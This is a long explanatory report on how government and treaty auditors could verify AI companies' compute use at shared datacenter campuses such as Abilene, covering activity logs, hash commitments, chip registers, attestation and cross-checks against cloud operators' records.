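# Government Auditors on Shared AI Compute Campuses: Logs, Access and Verification

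## What government auditors on an AI compute campus would be there to do

A government auditor on an AI compute campus would work at a site where several AI companies run datacenters and check what the companies do with their chips. Each company would keep an activity log, a record of every job its chips run. The auditors would compare the log with their own evidence, some of it from monitoring devices that they trust and the company does not control. As of December 2026, no government runs such an arrangement. The proposal draws on recent plans, prototypes, and the inspection regimes that states built for older technologies such as missiles. Its supporters want auditors because governments have begun to consider limits on training powerful AI models but have no dependable way to find out whether a company, or another country, keeps to them.

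### The campus and the companies on it

An AI datacenter is one or more buildings full of processors made for AI work. Many of these AI chips are graphics processing units (GPUs) from the American company Nvidia, though Google and Amazon design their own. Epoch AI is a research group that tracks the largest sites through satellite images and permits. It counts neighbouring buildings as one datacenter if they share a hardware owner or a facility operator and, as a rule of thumb, stand within 10 km of each other. The 99 datacenters on its list have room for computing equipment that would draw 15.7 gigawatts, more than New York City draws at its peak.

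Companies use the chips to experiment, train models and run them. Training creates or changes a model by processing a large body of data and adjusting the model's internal numbers, called weights, until its output improves. Inference runs a finished model to produce output, such as the answer to a customer's question. The same chips can do either, so an auditor cannot determine how a company uses its chips just by counting them.

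In this report, a campus is a single site where several companies' datacenters share land, power or network links. The clearest example is in Abilene, Texas. In March 2026 Microsoft took over a construction project there that OpenAI had declined, which will make the two companies neighbours on one tract of land (O'Brien 2026, *Microsoft is picking up a Texas data center project OpenAI didn’t want*). OpenAI's part has eight buildings with about 4 million square feet and 1.2 gigawatts of power, according to the developer, Crusoe (2025). Microsoft's part adds two buildings and 900 megawatts, which Crusoe (2026) expects to bring the whole site to about 2.1 gigawatts.

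Only OpenAI's side of the campus is running so far. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* puts its capacity on 1 November 2026 at the equivalent of about 1.02 million H100s, an older Nvidia chip used as a unit of measure. That figure assumes that all eight buildings are running, but Oracle had confirmed only six by September. The number of physical chips is smaller because the chips at Abilene are newer and faster than the H100. Epoch AI estimates that the first building has about 50,000 chips, equivalent to 127,000 H100s. On Microsoft's side, Epoch AI's *Crusoe Abilene Expansion* projects the first building for September 2027 and the second for that November.

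Several other companies are involved in the site. The datacenters stand on the Lancium Clean Campus, named after an energy and infrastructure company that Crusoe joined there in 2024. Crusoe constructs the buildings. Oracle, a cloud provider, owns the chips that OpenAI uses, while Microsoft owns its own. Electricity comes from the regional grid, which includes nearby wind farms, and from a 350-megawatt gas plant on OpenAI's side. Microsoft's side is to have a 900-megawatt plant. These roles vary by site. ServerNews' *Crusoe и Lancium построят в Техасе очередной гигаваттный ИИ ЦОД* (2026) reported that at Childress, also in Texas, Lancium owns the land and will build the power infrastructure and manage the site for another Crusoe campus.

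The number of companies involved partly helps an auditor. OpenAI would write the log of its workloads, but Oracle has the delivery records for the chips, and the electricity supplier has the meter readings. A company that left a training run out of its log would have to make the omission consistent with the records of other firms, which have their own reasons to count accurately. The number of companies also complicates the audit, because a right to enter OpenAI's offices would not give an auditor a right to see Oracle's inventory.

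### Logged, truthfully logged, and safe

Suppose a company on the campus has 20,000 AI chips, and its log for March has an entry for one training run on all of them for ten days. The entry gives the model's name and describes the data. It covers 4.8 million chip-hours, where a chip-hour is one AI chip reserved or running for one hour.

Auditors could check whether the company keeps a log with an entry for every workload. They could also check whether the log is true and complete, meaning that the chips did what the entries describe and no work is missing. A third, separate question is whether the work was safe.

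A log entry can be accurate even when the model it describes is dangerous. Suppose the auditors confirm that the March entry correctly records the run's chips, dates, data and resulting model, but the run also made the model very good at finding and exploiting flaws in the software of hospitals and power grids. No auditor could discover that by checking the entry more carefully, because the danger depends on what the model can do and who can use it. Conversely, a company with harmless models may keep sloppy records.

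A true and complete log still matters indirectly for safety, because auditors can only test the models they know about. If the company trained a second model and left it out of the log, the auditors might assess the first correctly and still not know whether the second was safe.

How much the auditors have to examine depends on the rule they enforce. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of tentative proposals from a small forecasting and policy group, includes rules that require very different amounts of scrutiny. One would oblige AI companies to spend at least, say, 70% of their compute on inference for outside customers, which leaves less for building stronger models. To enforce it, auditors need a truthful account of how the chip-hours were used and some assurance that the company does not train on its customers' data, but they don't need to judge whether any model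 is dangerous.

Another of the group's rules would reserve perhaps 25% of compute for safety research. A truthful log would not be enough to enforce this rule, because someone would also have to decide whether an experiment labeled "safety" is safety research. The group expects regulators to do this badly, because the company knows far more than they do and because most research mixes safety work with work that makes models more capable. The group therefore proposes requiring the company to publish the code and results of everything it runs on that share of its chips. The company would then gain little by slipping in other research, since its competitors would benefit too.

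The most demanding proposal would cap risk itself, for instance at a 1% chance per month of a catastrophe that ends humanity or permanently strips it of control. The auditors would then have to judge safety themselves. The group considers this the best regime if done well, but also the hardest to do competently.

### An auditor from home and an auditor from the other side

A company at Abilene might one day admit an auditor from the US government, and under a treaty it might also have to admit one from the Chinese government. Both auditors would look for much the same things, but they could rely on very different help.

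The home government's auditor can rely on the government's legal powers to fine the company, question its staff and protect employees who report a false log. The AI Futures Project thinks interviews and whistleblower protection might suffice to check how a company divides its compute if the penalties are harsh enough, though it would prefer auditors, from the government or a private body, with the access of a privileged employee. The United Nations' advisory brief *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) also lists whistleblower protection as one of four ways to verify what AI developers do, along with audits by people, software records that are difficult to falsify, and mechanisms in the hardware. According to the brief, audits by people require some access and some trust, and there is usually some of both between a company and its own government.

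It has limits even there, because the company may fear that officials will use a safety finding to punish a firm the government dislikes. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that its own risk ceiling could be abused this way, and says that a simple limit on compute is harder to abuse because it applies equally to every frontier company.

A treaty partner's auditor can't rely on most of the legal support available to a domestic one. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, describes a Prover, the state that tries to show it is keeping an agreement, and a Verifier, the state that examines the evidence. In a mutual agreement, each state is both. Because the Prover's government might be helping the company cheat, the Verifier can't rely on that country's courts or whistleblower laws, or on records the government could have had forged.

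The Prover's equally serious worry is that the auditor is a spy. Harack and colleagues describe a "transparency-security tradeoff", in which a state believes that the openness that would prove its compliance would also make it less secure. They treat this tradeoff as the central political obstacle to some of the agreements they study.

Engineers who design for this case therefore assume that both sides are hostile. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* assumes they are states with the best hacking skills in the world. Its design goals are that the Verifier should be confident that any evasion is either very likely to be caught or too small to matter, and that the monitoring system should not make the Prover's facility less secure. A related draft design, *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, does not require both sides to trust any of the same digital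 parts. The two sides share only simple analog components, which either can inspect, and otherwise rely on repeated computations, cross-checks and physical surveillance.

A home auditor can ask for a login to the company's systems and read the log on a screen. A treaty partner's auditor would probably never get a login, because hackers could use it to break in, and would have little reason to trust what the screen showed.

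### From counting chips to Plan A

The idea that a government could oversee AI through its hardware predates any plan for resident auditors by some years. An article in Lawfare gives the usual reasons. Large AI projects are hard to hide because they need thousands of chips and a great deal of power. An owner can withhold a chip far more easily than anyone can withhold an idea or a copied file. Chips have a known speed, so their use can be measured. Only a few firms in the world can make them.

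The first inspection schemes based on this reasoning were modest. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposed that international inspectors visit datacenters, count the chips and install security cameras, mainly to make sure that declared chips stay where they are. States could start immediately if they granted access. The cameras would show inspectors that the chips were still there, but not what they were computing. Harack and colleagues found the same limit with remote monitoring. Satellites and intelligence services can reveal the broad outlines of another state's computing and power infrastructure, but they cannot reliably reveal what the machines compute without the cooperation of the state that owns them.

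In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040*, subtitled *Plan A*, a scenario it describes as a recommendation and not a prediction. In the scenario, the United States and China agree to control the pace of AI development together, and superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a blogger who wrote some of the scenario's text, the agreement has to be "trustless", meaning it must hold even if each side expects the other to cheat whenever it can.

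The two governments first take joint control of the supply of new chips, with inspectors in the factories. They then trace existing chips, nearly all of them by the plan's estimate, through customer records and because large datacenters are hard to hide. Finally, they move the chips into licensed datacenters called whitesites, and each side may send auditors to the other's whitesites. The auditors mainly check that the monitoring equipment is in place and that nobody has tampered with it. AI companies continue to train and sell models inside the whitesites, under a capability limit that both countries raise together.

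Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* says this would require chip factories, buyers and datacenters to register with the government and submit to inspection. A datacenter that trains models would enter basic facts, such as the size of its training runs, in a public database, and someone would have to be able to prove that it runs the code it claims to run. These requirements amount to a log and a way to check it, though the post doesn't use those terms. In response to critics who called the scheme a global panopticon, the post argues that the United States already regulates the makers and sellers of addictive medicines in much the same way, with registration, inspections and a sales database. The comparison is fair for the paperwork but fits foreign auditors less well, because pharmacies don't have to admit inspectors from a rival power.

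The plan leaves open how much the auditors would see and whom they could tell. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of the plan's co-authors, describes three settings. In the most open, companies publish all their training code and algorithms and keep only the model weights and some data secret. In the middle one, a select group of auditors and researchers sees the code while cut off from the outside world for a long period, and sends out redacted reports. In the most closed, the people inside may send out only a periodic one-bit signal, in effect a yes or a no. The co-author guesses that the wider world would get about 90%, 40% and 0%, respectively, of the information that matters for safety decisions. The figures are rough, but the order is hardly in doubt. The co-author prefers the open end, arguing that good safety rules need scrutiny from many informed people.

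The same essay reports an estimate from within the team that such a deal has about a 50% chance of breaking down or seriously degrading in its first ten years. This risk explains the plan's oddest feature, putting America's new datacenters in Mongolia and China's in Canada. Neither country could defend its datacenters so close to the other, so each would have reason to destroy its own machines as it left the deal, and neither would end up with all of the machines.

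In Plan A, the treaty comes first and serious domestic regulation follows. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, written soon after, acknowledges that the reverse may happen, with auditors from the home government coming first and foreign auditors later.

### What exists in December 2026

The campuses exist or soon will, and there are already some controls on who may buy chips. Astral Codex Ten reports that, as part of a policy of selling certain chips to China, the United States has since January 2026 required chipmakers to identify their customers, certify the customers' physical security and have an outside laboratory test the chips' performance. None of these rules lets officials see what a chip computes.

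Several legal frameworks single out powerful models by the amount of compute used to train them. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang note that enforcement still relies on companies' own reports because there is no technical way to verify a training run. Private assessors have begun to work inside some AI companies, and members of Congress have drafted bills that would send in government evaluators, but no whitesite exists and no treaty provides for one. Even in the scenario, Plan A does not become politically feasible until 2028 or 2029.

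The monitoring technology is at the stage of designs and early prototypes. A May 2026 workshop on how outsiders can get trustworthy evidence about AI systems drew more than 100 researchers and engineers, according to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026). Estimates of the time still needed differ, partly because they cover different things. Astral Codex Ten, whose author had recommended grants to groups developing the equipment that Plan A calls for, estimates that it could be ready in one to two years. Harack and colleagues judge that states could not verify rules about datacenter computations today but could after five years of serious effort, though elsewhere they say "a few years". Their estimate is for a working system under deliberately pessimistic assumptions, including that developers can spread training over many small datacenters and that the rules must also cover military and intelligence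 uses. Auditors from the home government would have an easier task at a single large commercial campus such as Abilene.

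## What each company has to record

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, November 2026) contains the most detailed public scheme for an activity log. It proposes that each AI company keep a database of all the compute it uses, with an entry for every workload, meaning one job on the chips, such as a training run, an experiment or a stretch of work for a customer. Dean and Larsen, who work at the AI Futures Project, had private auditors in mind and mainly want to know how a company divides its compute between research and customers. Government auditors on a campus would need much the same entries, because they too would start from the company's own account of its chips.

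### The entries

Every entry gives the type of chip, the time window and the chip-hours. The other fields depend on the type of workload. Dean and Larsen distinguish research and development (R&D), inference for outside customers, inference for the company's own use, and monitoring, in which a model checks other workloads for misuse. The table shows an invented entry of each type for the 20,000-chip company in the earlier example.

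| Field | R&D | External inference | Internal inference | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entry | R-1041 | E-5530 | I-0088 | M-0207 |
| User | J. Ortiz, engineer | Customer's API key, ending 4c1d | J. Ortiz's API key, ending 9e07 | Safeguards team |
| Chips | 512 GB200 | 16 GB200 | 8 GB200 | 4 GB200 |
| Time window | 12 March, 10:00–16:00 | 12 March, 00:00–20:00 | 12 March, 09:00–14:00 | 12 March, 00:00–20:00 |
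| Chip-hours | 3,072 | 320 | 40 | 80 |
| Model | no field | Model 5 | Model 6 preview | Misuse classifier 3 |
| Data | Training script, web text set 9 | 40 million tokens | 6 million tokens | 40 million tokens |
| Transcript | no field | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| Feeds into training? | no field | No | No | no field |
| Links | Started by I-0088; started R-1042 | none | Started R-1041 | Watches E-5530 |

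The GB200 is a recent Nvidia product. An API key is a code that identifies the account a program uses to send requests to a model, and tokens are the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. The transcript contains the model's input and output, and the company keeps it unless it has agreed with the customer to retain nothing.

An R&D entry identifies the code and datasets, so an auditor can look up what the job was supposed to do. It has no field for a model, and auditors would probably want to add one for training runs, with a fingerprint of the finished weights. Otherwise they could not connect a run to the model that later appears in the inference entries.

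The question about training appears under both kinds of inference. External inference needs it because a company with a limit on its research could otherwise generate training data through its customer-facing service and count the chip-hours as sales. The company must declare any customer traffic it trains on, whether directly or after paraphrasing.

The records are linked because people no longer start every job. AI agents, models that carry out tasks by themselves, now write code, launch experiments and pass work to other agents. Anthropic estimated that AI-driven work made up about 12% of its AI R&D compute in one week of July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). In the table, an agent working for Ortiz began at 09:00 and an hour later started an experiment, which started another job. An auditor puzzled by R-1041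 can follow the link back to the agent's session and read in the transcript what Ortiz asked for. The links also make it harder to delete a record without a trace. If the company removed R-1041, I-0088 and R-1042 would still refer to it.

Links from monitoring entries to workloads let auditors list every workload that a monitor watched and examine the rest, which might include agents that ran with no supervision.

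Chips that serve customers usually handle many requests at once, so a typical external entry would record a calculated share of a chip's time. In the example, one customer has 16 chips to itself, so no such calculation is needed. It can also be unclear which company should log the work. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* points out that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models also run on the clouds of partners such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The developer earns part of the revenue but may not control the chips, and so may be unable to switch them to research. For auditors on a campus, the simplest rule would be that whoever controls the chips writes the entry and names the model's developer. Without some such rule, two companies could each omit the same work because they expect the other to record it.

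### From entries to a report every two weeks

A large company's log would contain millions of entries and be too long and too revealing to publish. Dean and Larsen therefore want companies to publish a short summary of it, perhaps every two weeks, showing what share of their compute went to each use.

The first step is to convert different chips into a common unit, usually the H100-equivalent. Epoch AI's figures for the first building at Abilene imply about 2.5 H100s per chip. At that ratio, the 3,072 chip-hours of R-1041 would count as about 7,700 H100-hours. The ratio is partly a matter of choice, since a newer chip may be three times as fast as an older one at one task and twice as fast at another. This choice can change research's share of the compute. Suppose a company does research on 10,000 older chips and serves customers on 10,000 newer ones. Research takes 33% of the compute if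 a newer chip counts as two older ones, but only 25% if it counts as three. Dean and Larsen propose that companies publish their ratios.

Next, people and AI systems classify the work by whether it advances capabilities, meaning what the company's models can do. Work with any such effect counts as capabilities work, even if it also improves safety. This includes experimenting with algorithms, generating and filtering data, training stronger models, and running internal inference that helps with any of these. Dean and Larsen admit they have no precise definition. In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) propose counting doubtful cases as capabilities work.

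The company then estimates how much of its compute was idle. Some machines are spares, some are down for repair, and new racks may sit unused for weeks. An accurate log needs this category, but a company could also use it to hide work, so auditors need separate evidence that the chips were idle.

Dean and Larsen give an example of the result. It is illustrative and does not describe any real company:

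| Use of compute | Share |
|---|---|
| Capabilities R&D | 64% |
| Serving customers | 19% |
| Customer traffic that feeds into training | 2% |
| Safeguard classifiers (monitoring) | 4% |
| Other R&D | 4% |
| Idle | 7% |

The shares add up to 100% only if the 2% is separate from the 19%. Adding the 2% to capabilities R&D gives 66%, the total for capabilities that Larsen and Dean quote. The version on their group's blog, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026), also shows how the example might change under a cap. Capabilities R&D falls to 19%, customers get 51%, and safeguards and other R&D get 11% each.

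The available figures are hard to compare. Anthropic's compute bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.9 billion. Most of it went to R&D and less than a third, by estimate, to serving customers, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026), which draws on the company's stock market filing. OpenAI's compute in 2025 was split roughly evenly between R&D and inference, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*. Anthropic also estimated that safety work took about 6% of its AI R&D compute in the July week, which happens to match the example, where other R&D is 4 parts in 68. But the filing's figures are in dollars, Epoch AI relied on reported figures, and the safety estimate covers a single week and uses Anthropic's own definition of safety work. If every company reported the same categories in the same unit, auditors could at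 least spot an outlier.

Besides the percentages, the report would explain how the company and its auditor reached them, list the discrepancies that the auditor could not resolve, and estimate the error rate. It would also describe perhaps 30 projects that the company did not count as capabilities work, drawn at random in proportion to their compute. A project that used 10% of all non-capabilities compute would have about a 96% chance of appearing at least once in 30 draws, while one that used 1% would have about a 26% chance. A company could still pass off a small capabilities project as something else, but trying this with a large one would be risky.

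Dean and Larsen want companies to publish the report somewhere that false statements have consequences. They would start with the safety frameworks that companies publish under SB 53, a California law on frontier AI, and move as soon as possible to financial disclosures or a dedicated regulation. They don't expect this to stop executives who are determined to lie, or staff who conspire without the leadership's knowledge. But they think chief executives and boards would check their numbers much more carefully if they faced real liability. This seems right, since financial reporting works in roughly the same way.

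Anthropic has begun doing some of this voluntarily. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* lists compute allocation as one of three things the company now measures, and says that outside evaluators working inside the company will monitor such figures. Those evaluators come from private organizations. Government auditors would probably want the underlying log entries, and could leave the percentages to the public.

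### Why plans to slow AI development need the log

Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that almost every proposal for slowing AI development, short of switching the chips off, depends on reports like these. Lifland defines a verified compute allocation disclosure as a record, checked by an outside auditor, of how a company uses its compute. Publishing the record is desirable but not essential.

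A cap on research compute obviously requires this information, and Lifland argues that other rules require it too. Some proposals, for example, require only safeguards, such as monitoring AI agents. But a government must be able to act against a company that lacks the safeguards, usually by stopping it from starting large training runs. Someone then has to confirm that none of the company's datacenters is doing one. A company can evade almost any rule of this kind by doing the forbidden work on unmonitored compute, so the auditors have to establish that the compute they can see is used as the company claims and that there is no other compute.

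A rule about deployment can require several checks. Suppose a company may not use a new model for its own research until some months after training it. Auditors would have to check that no internal workload runs the model during that time, that no supposed customer is using it to do research and passing the results back, and that the company is not using a competitor's newer model instead. On a shared campus, auditors with access to both companies' logs could look for use of a competitor's model by comparing one company's customer entries with its neighbour's R&D entries.

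Lifland also thinks it is a mistake to delay training runs while research continues as before. The company would accumulate better algorithms that it was not yet allowed to use, and it could make a sudden jump in capability when the delay ended. In the meantime, someone might steal the algorithms. Avoiding these problems requires slowing the research itself, so the auditors need to know how much compute the research uses.

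The argument is convincing about hidden compute but less so about the need for a detailed breakdown, because some narrow rules would not require one. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes a limit on the capacity of the network cables leading into and out of a group of chips. The chips could still be used to answer text questions, but they could not efficiently join a large distributed training run. Inspectors would have to know where the chips were, but they could check the limit without seeing any code or knowing who asked what.

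Critics have so far argued more about the rule than about the log. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, would rather block internal use of new models than move compute away from research. elifland and romeo (2026) reply in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* that caps are about as good or slightly better, and that the best policy would combine the two. If Lifland is right about deployment rules, Hubinger's preferred policy would also need the log.

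Lifland rates his own confidence as medium, and Larsen and Dean are "not very confident in any given detail" of their scheme. The three are colleagues, so their agreement is weak evidence, but others have reached similar views. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary* rejects token taxes, bans on new datacenters and six-month pauses as standalone measures, and recommends a hard cap on total R&D compute. The think tank IFP would wait until automated AI research crossed a danger threshold and then give companies incentives to move resources elsewhere. Wheatley (2026) reported in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* that Anthropic has called compute "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research. None of these plans could work for long if a company could edit its log afterwards.

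### Making later changes visible

Auditors can guard against such editing without reading the log or holding a copy. They need a hash of it, a short fingerprint that a standard formula computes from the data. SHA-256, a common formula, turns data of any length into a 32-byte fingerprint. If someone changes one digit in the log, the hash changes completely, and a good formula makes it infeasible to find other data with the same hash.

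The company computes a hash of the log and gives it to the auditors at a fixed time. This is called a commitment, because the auditors will catch any later change to the log when they ask to see it. But to check one entry against a single hash of the whole log, the auditors would need the entire log, including much that the company has good reasons to keep from them.

A hash tree, also called a Merkle tree, solves this problem. The company hashes each entry separately, joins the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats this until a single hash, the root, is left. Only the root goes to the auditors. With four entries A, B, C and D, the calculation is

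root = H( H( H(A), H(B) ), H( H(C), H(D) ) )

where H stands for the hash formula. Suppose the auditors want to check C. The company gives them C itself, the hash of D, and the combined hash of A and B. They hash C, join the result with the hash of D and hash again, then join that with the hash for A and B and hash once more. If the answer equals the root they already have, C is the entry to which the company committed. They have learned nothing about the other three except their hashes.

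To check one entry in a log of four, the auditors need two extra hashes from the company, and each doubling of the log adds one more. Checking one entry in a log of 2^20 (1,048,576) entries therefore takes 20 hashes, a total of 640 bytes.

Because log entries have a predictable format, someone who had the hash of an entry could guess its contents, hash each guess and look for a match. The risk is small, and the company can prevent it by adding a long random number to each entry before hashing it and revealing that number only when the auditors open the entry.

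The timing of the commitments matters more than the choice of formula. The company can rewrite its records until it sends the root that commits to them. If it sent a root every two weeks, it would have up to two weeks to alter the record of an awkward experiment. Hourly commitments would reduce that to an hour and add very little data, since a root is only 32 bytes. The company should log a long training run when it starts as well as when it ends. Otherwise, it could wait until the run was over to decide how to label it. The auditors should choose which entries to inspect only after they have the root, so that the company cannot tailor those entries to the inspection.

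If auditors from two governments work on the same campus, the company should send both the same root. The auditors could then compare the roots they received to tell whether the company was keeping a separate log for each government. If the company makes an honest mistake in an entry, it should leave that entry in place and add a correction that refers to it, so that the auditors see both.

The hash checks can prove that an entry has not changed since the company committed to it, but not that the entry was true when the company wrote it. A company could run a secret training job at 10:00, log it as work for a customer, commit to that entry at 11:00 and pass every later check. A job that was never logged leaves no trace in the tree. The commitment still makes lying riskier, because the company has to decide what to claim before it knows which entries the auditors will pick and what their other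 evidence will show.

### The records that cloud operators already keep

Datacenter operators already record some of that other evidence for their own purposes. A scheduler, the program that assigns jobs to free chips, typically records who submitted each job, which machines it ran on, and when it started and stopped. A cloud provider also needs billing records of how many chip-hours each customer used, and it may measure how busy the chips were and how much power they drew.

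Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, propose that the US government use such records to enforce possible limits on how much compute foreign cloud providers may sell to certain customers. In what they call a compute provisioning audit, the provider gathers its allocation logs and its billing or usage records and calculates for each customer

compute = peak operations per second × utilization × active seconds × number of chips

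Utilization is the fraction of a chip's top speed that a job achieves. The experiment in R-1041 used 512 chips for six hours, or 21,600 seconds. If each chip can do 2.5 × 10^15 operations per second and runs at 40% of that, the job used about 1.1 × 10^22 operations. If the provider cannot measure utilization, it may assume a standard value or work it out from the power consumption. A wrong assumption causes a proportional error in the operation count, so if the chips actually ran at 20%, the job used half as many operations. The provider then adds up each customer's jobs, compares the total with the chip-hours it billed, and reports twice a year to the government or to an accredited private auditor.

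These records give auditors less information than Dean and Larsen's log would. They show that a customer had certain chips for a certain time, but usually not whether it trained a model on them or which model it ran. A customer that rents a whole building for years may appear in the billing records as a single line covering every chip, every month. Oracle's records for OpenAI at Abilene could look much like that, in which case only OpenAI's scheduler would show how the chips were divided among jobs.

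The landlord's records are useful because the company being audited doesn't keep them. If OpenAI's log showed half the chips in a building idle while Oracle's measurements showed them busy, auditors could ask why. A company that owns its chips, as Microsoft will on its side of the campus, has no outside landlord, so its scheduler and billing records are less trustworthy. Avellar and Grunewald rate the effectiveness of these audits as medium because a sophisticated evader could get around them, for example by spreading the work over several providers. They suggest that providers share information to catch this, as banks do to catch fraud. They also acknowledge that most of their methods depend on documents that companies supply and could falsify.

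Auditors also cannot assume that every useful record exists. When Avellar and Grunewald wrote, the general record-keeping requirements in US export rules did not include chip inventory logs. Datacenters with Data Center Validated End User status did have to keep these logs and report twice a year. A government would have to create such an obligation for most sites on a campus.

### How long to keep records, and what to do about gaps

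A hash is useless if the company has deleted the entry behind it, so any logging rule needs a retention period. The right length depends on what the company is storing. A million entries of a thousand bytes each would take up only one gigabyte, so a company could easily keep them for as long as anyone might want to question its conduct. Transcripts are much larger and contain customers' private information. Datasets and copies of a model saved during training are larger still.

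It would make sense for the company to keep the entries and their hashes for many years, and the bulky material for a shorter time, but at least until auditors have had the chance to draw a sample and finish checking it. That minimum depends on the audit cycle. If auditors review the records twice a year, they may ask in July about a job from early January, and the company must still have the code and data. With a two-week cycle, the company could delete this material much sooner for most jobs. Problems with a model may come to light long after its training, so the company should keep the records of the training run at least until it retires the model.

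Even a careful company will have gaps in its logs. The logging software may crash while the chips keep working, or an engineer may log in to a machine directly and run something without the scheduler. If the auditors treat every gap as cheating, companies will be tempted to invent entries to fill the gaps. It would be better to require companies to record each gap, including the chips affected, the times and the suspected cause. The auditors could then watch for patterns, such as a logger that fails mainly at night or always on the same group of machines.

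The importance of a gap in the records depends on how much work could fit into it. In what *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls compute accounting, a datacenter keeps a registry of what its chips do, lets others verify it, and then shows that too few chip-hours remain for a violation. For the company with 20,000 chips, a gap of 1% in March is 148,800 chip-hours. That is 3% of what its ten-day training run used, but enough to repeat the experiment in R-1041 about 48 times. A gap that might be harmless under a rule about giant training runs might therefore be serious under a rule about research.

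## Matching the log to the chips on the campus

Auditors can't tell how much work is missing from a log unless they know how many chips the company has. If a company ran 20,000 chips but reported only 18,000, it could leave a tenth of its work out of the log and the totals would still add up. The auditors therefore have to count the chips themselves, determine which company controls each one, and update the count as machines arrive, fail and move.

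### A register of chips

The count would start from a register that the companies fill in. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted treaty rules for such a register in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Each country would register every cluster of AI chips with more computing power than 16 H100s. The register would give each cluster's location, the type and number of chips, the connections between them, and their serial numbers where available. Countries would update it at least every 90 days.

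Chips could arrive on a campus, work for two months and leave between two such updates. The draft deals with this by requiring 14 days' notice and approval from the treaty's technical body before anyone moves AI chips. It also counts broken and surplus chips as working until someone has certified their destruction. Otherwise a company could write off good chips as scrap and keep using them.

Auditors can check the register against documents. Avellar and Grunewald describe tracing a random sample of chips from the manufacturer to the building through purchase orders, invoices, shipping papers and warehouse receipts. A chip may pass through a server builder, a distributor and a reseller, so these records may be spread across several firms. Avellar and Grunewald still rate this check as weak on its own, because companies can forge documents.

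Auditors can also compare the declared chip count with the company's internal plans. According to *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026), frontier companies are likely to track their compute carefully to control costs and plan infrastructure, since a large training run needs months of planning and reserved hardware. A company that declared 90,000 chips while its engineers were scheduling work on 100,000 would have to keep two sets of records and hide one from the auditors.

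### Counting and identifying the chips

The chips come in racks, which makes the physical count easier. One of Nvidia's standard GB200 racks holds 72 chips, so 100,000 of them would fill about 1,390 racks. A small team could walk past all of these racks in a day or two.

The auditors should check in both directions. If they pick chips at random from the register and look for them, they can catch chips that have left the building. If 1% of the registered chips were missing or fake, a random sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one. But this would never catch chips that the company had left off the register, so the auditors should also pick racks on the floor and look up their chips in the register. They should visit every room with enough power and cooling to run AI chips, even if the floor plan labels it as something else.

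Serial numbers are easy to fake. In 2026 US prosecutors charged three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle AI chips to China. According to Avellar and Grunewald's account of the indictment, the scheme used non-working replica servers, with manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers, to stand in for machines already sent to China. During an inspection, one defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the facility's local law firm. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors check the credentials of everyone who meets them, look for tampering on the stickers and test whether the equipment works.

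A stronger test is attestation. Advanced AI chips contain unique secret keys. The auditor sends the chip a fresh random number, the chip signs it with its key, and the auditor checks the signature against a public key from the manufacturer. A dummy has no key, so it cannot produce the signature. Used this way, attestation confirms that a particular chip is present and switched on, but not what it has been computing.

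Attestation can be defeated if someone extracts the chip's key and uses it to make another device answer in the chip's name. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists physical tampering among the problems that still need research. A dummy could also pass the random number over the network to the real chip elsewhere and return its answer. The auditors could prevent this by disconnecting the rack from the network and querying it through their own cable. If the chip's maker were based in the inspected country, an auditor from a treaty partner would also worry that the country's government might have obtained the keys.

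Some proposals would locate chips by how quickly they answer a message from a server at a known place. This could show that a chip is in the wrong country, but it would be little help in telling apart buildings on the same campus. A signal crosses 500 metres of optical fibre in about 2.5 microseconds, and ordinary network delays vary by more than that.

Once the auditors have a good count, they can protect it with seals and cameras and repeat the full count less often. A numbered seal on a rack or a loading door lets the auditors see afterwards that someone opened it, though the seal won't stop anyone from doing so. Avellar and Grunewald suggest placing each camera in view of another and adding laser scanners that detect movement across a boundary, as in a system for nuclear inspections.

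The auditors would also record what passes through the doors. Normal traffic should be light. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at a US supercomputing centre, where staff replaced about 0.45% a year. At that rate, a campus with 200,000 chips would replace about 900 a year, or 17 a week, so an auditor could inspect every one. Newer chips may fail more or less often. Large deliveries would need more staff, but they should be easy to foresee because companies build very large datacenters in phases, building by building, as Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* notes.

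Resident auditors could also use a method that Avellar and Grunewald propose for exported chips, in which officials pick a chip at random and the owner has 24 to 48 hours to ship it to a place such as an embassy. On a campus, the company could bring the chip to the auditors' office within an hour or two, which would leave very little time to fetch it from a hidden site.

### The account for two weeks

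With a reliable count, the auditors can set up an equation for any period:

installed chips × hours = logged chip-hours + proven idle time + unexplained compute

Unexplained compute is whatever remains after the auditors have subtracted the logged work and the proven idle time. Suppose three companies on a campus have 100,000, 60,000 and 40,000 chips, and the auditors draw up an account every two weeks, or 336 hours. The campus then has 200,000 × 336 = 67.2 million chip-hours available. The other figures in this table are invented:

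| Chip-hours | Company A | Company B | Company C | Campus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Available | 33,600,000 | 20,160,000 | 13,440,000 | 67,200,000 |
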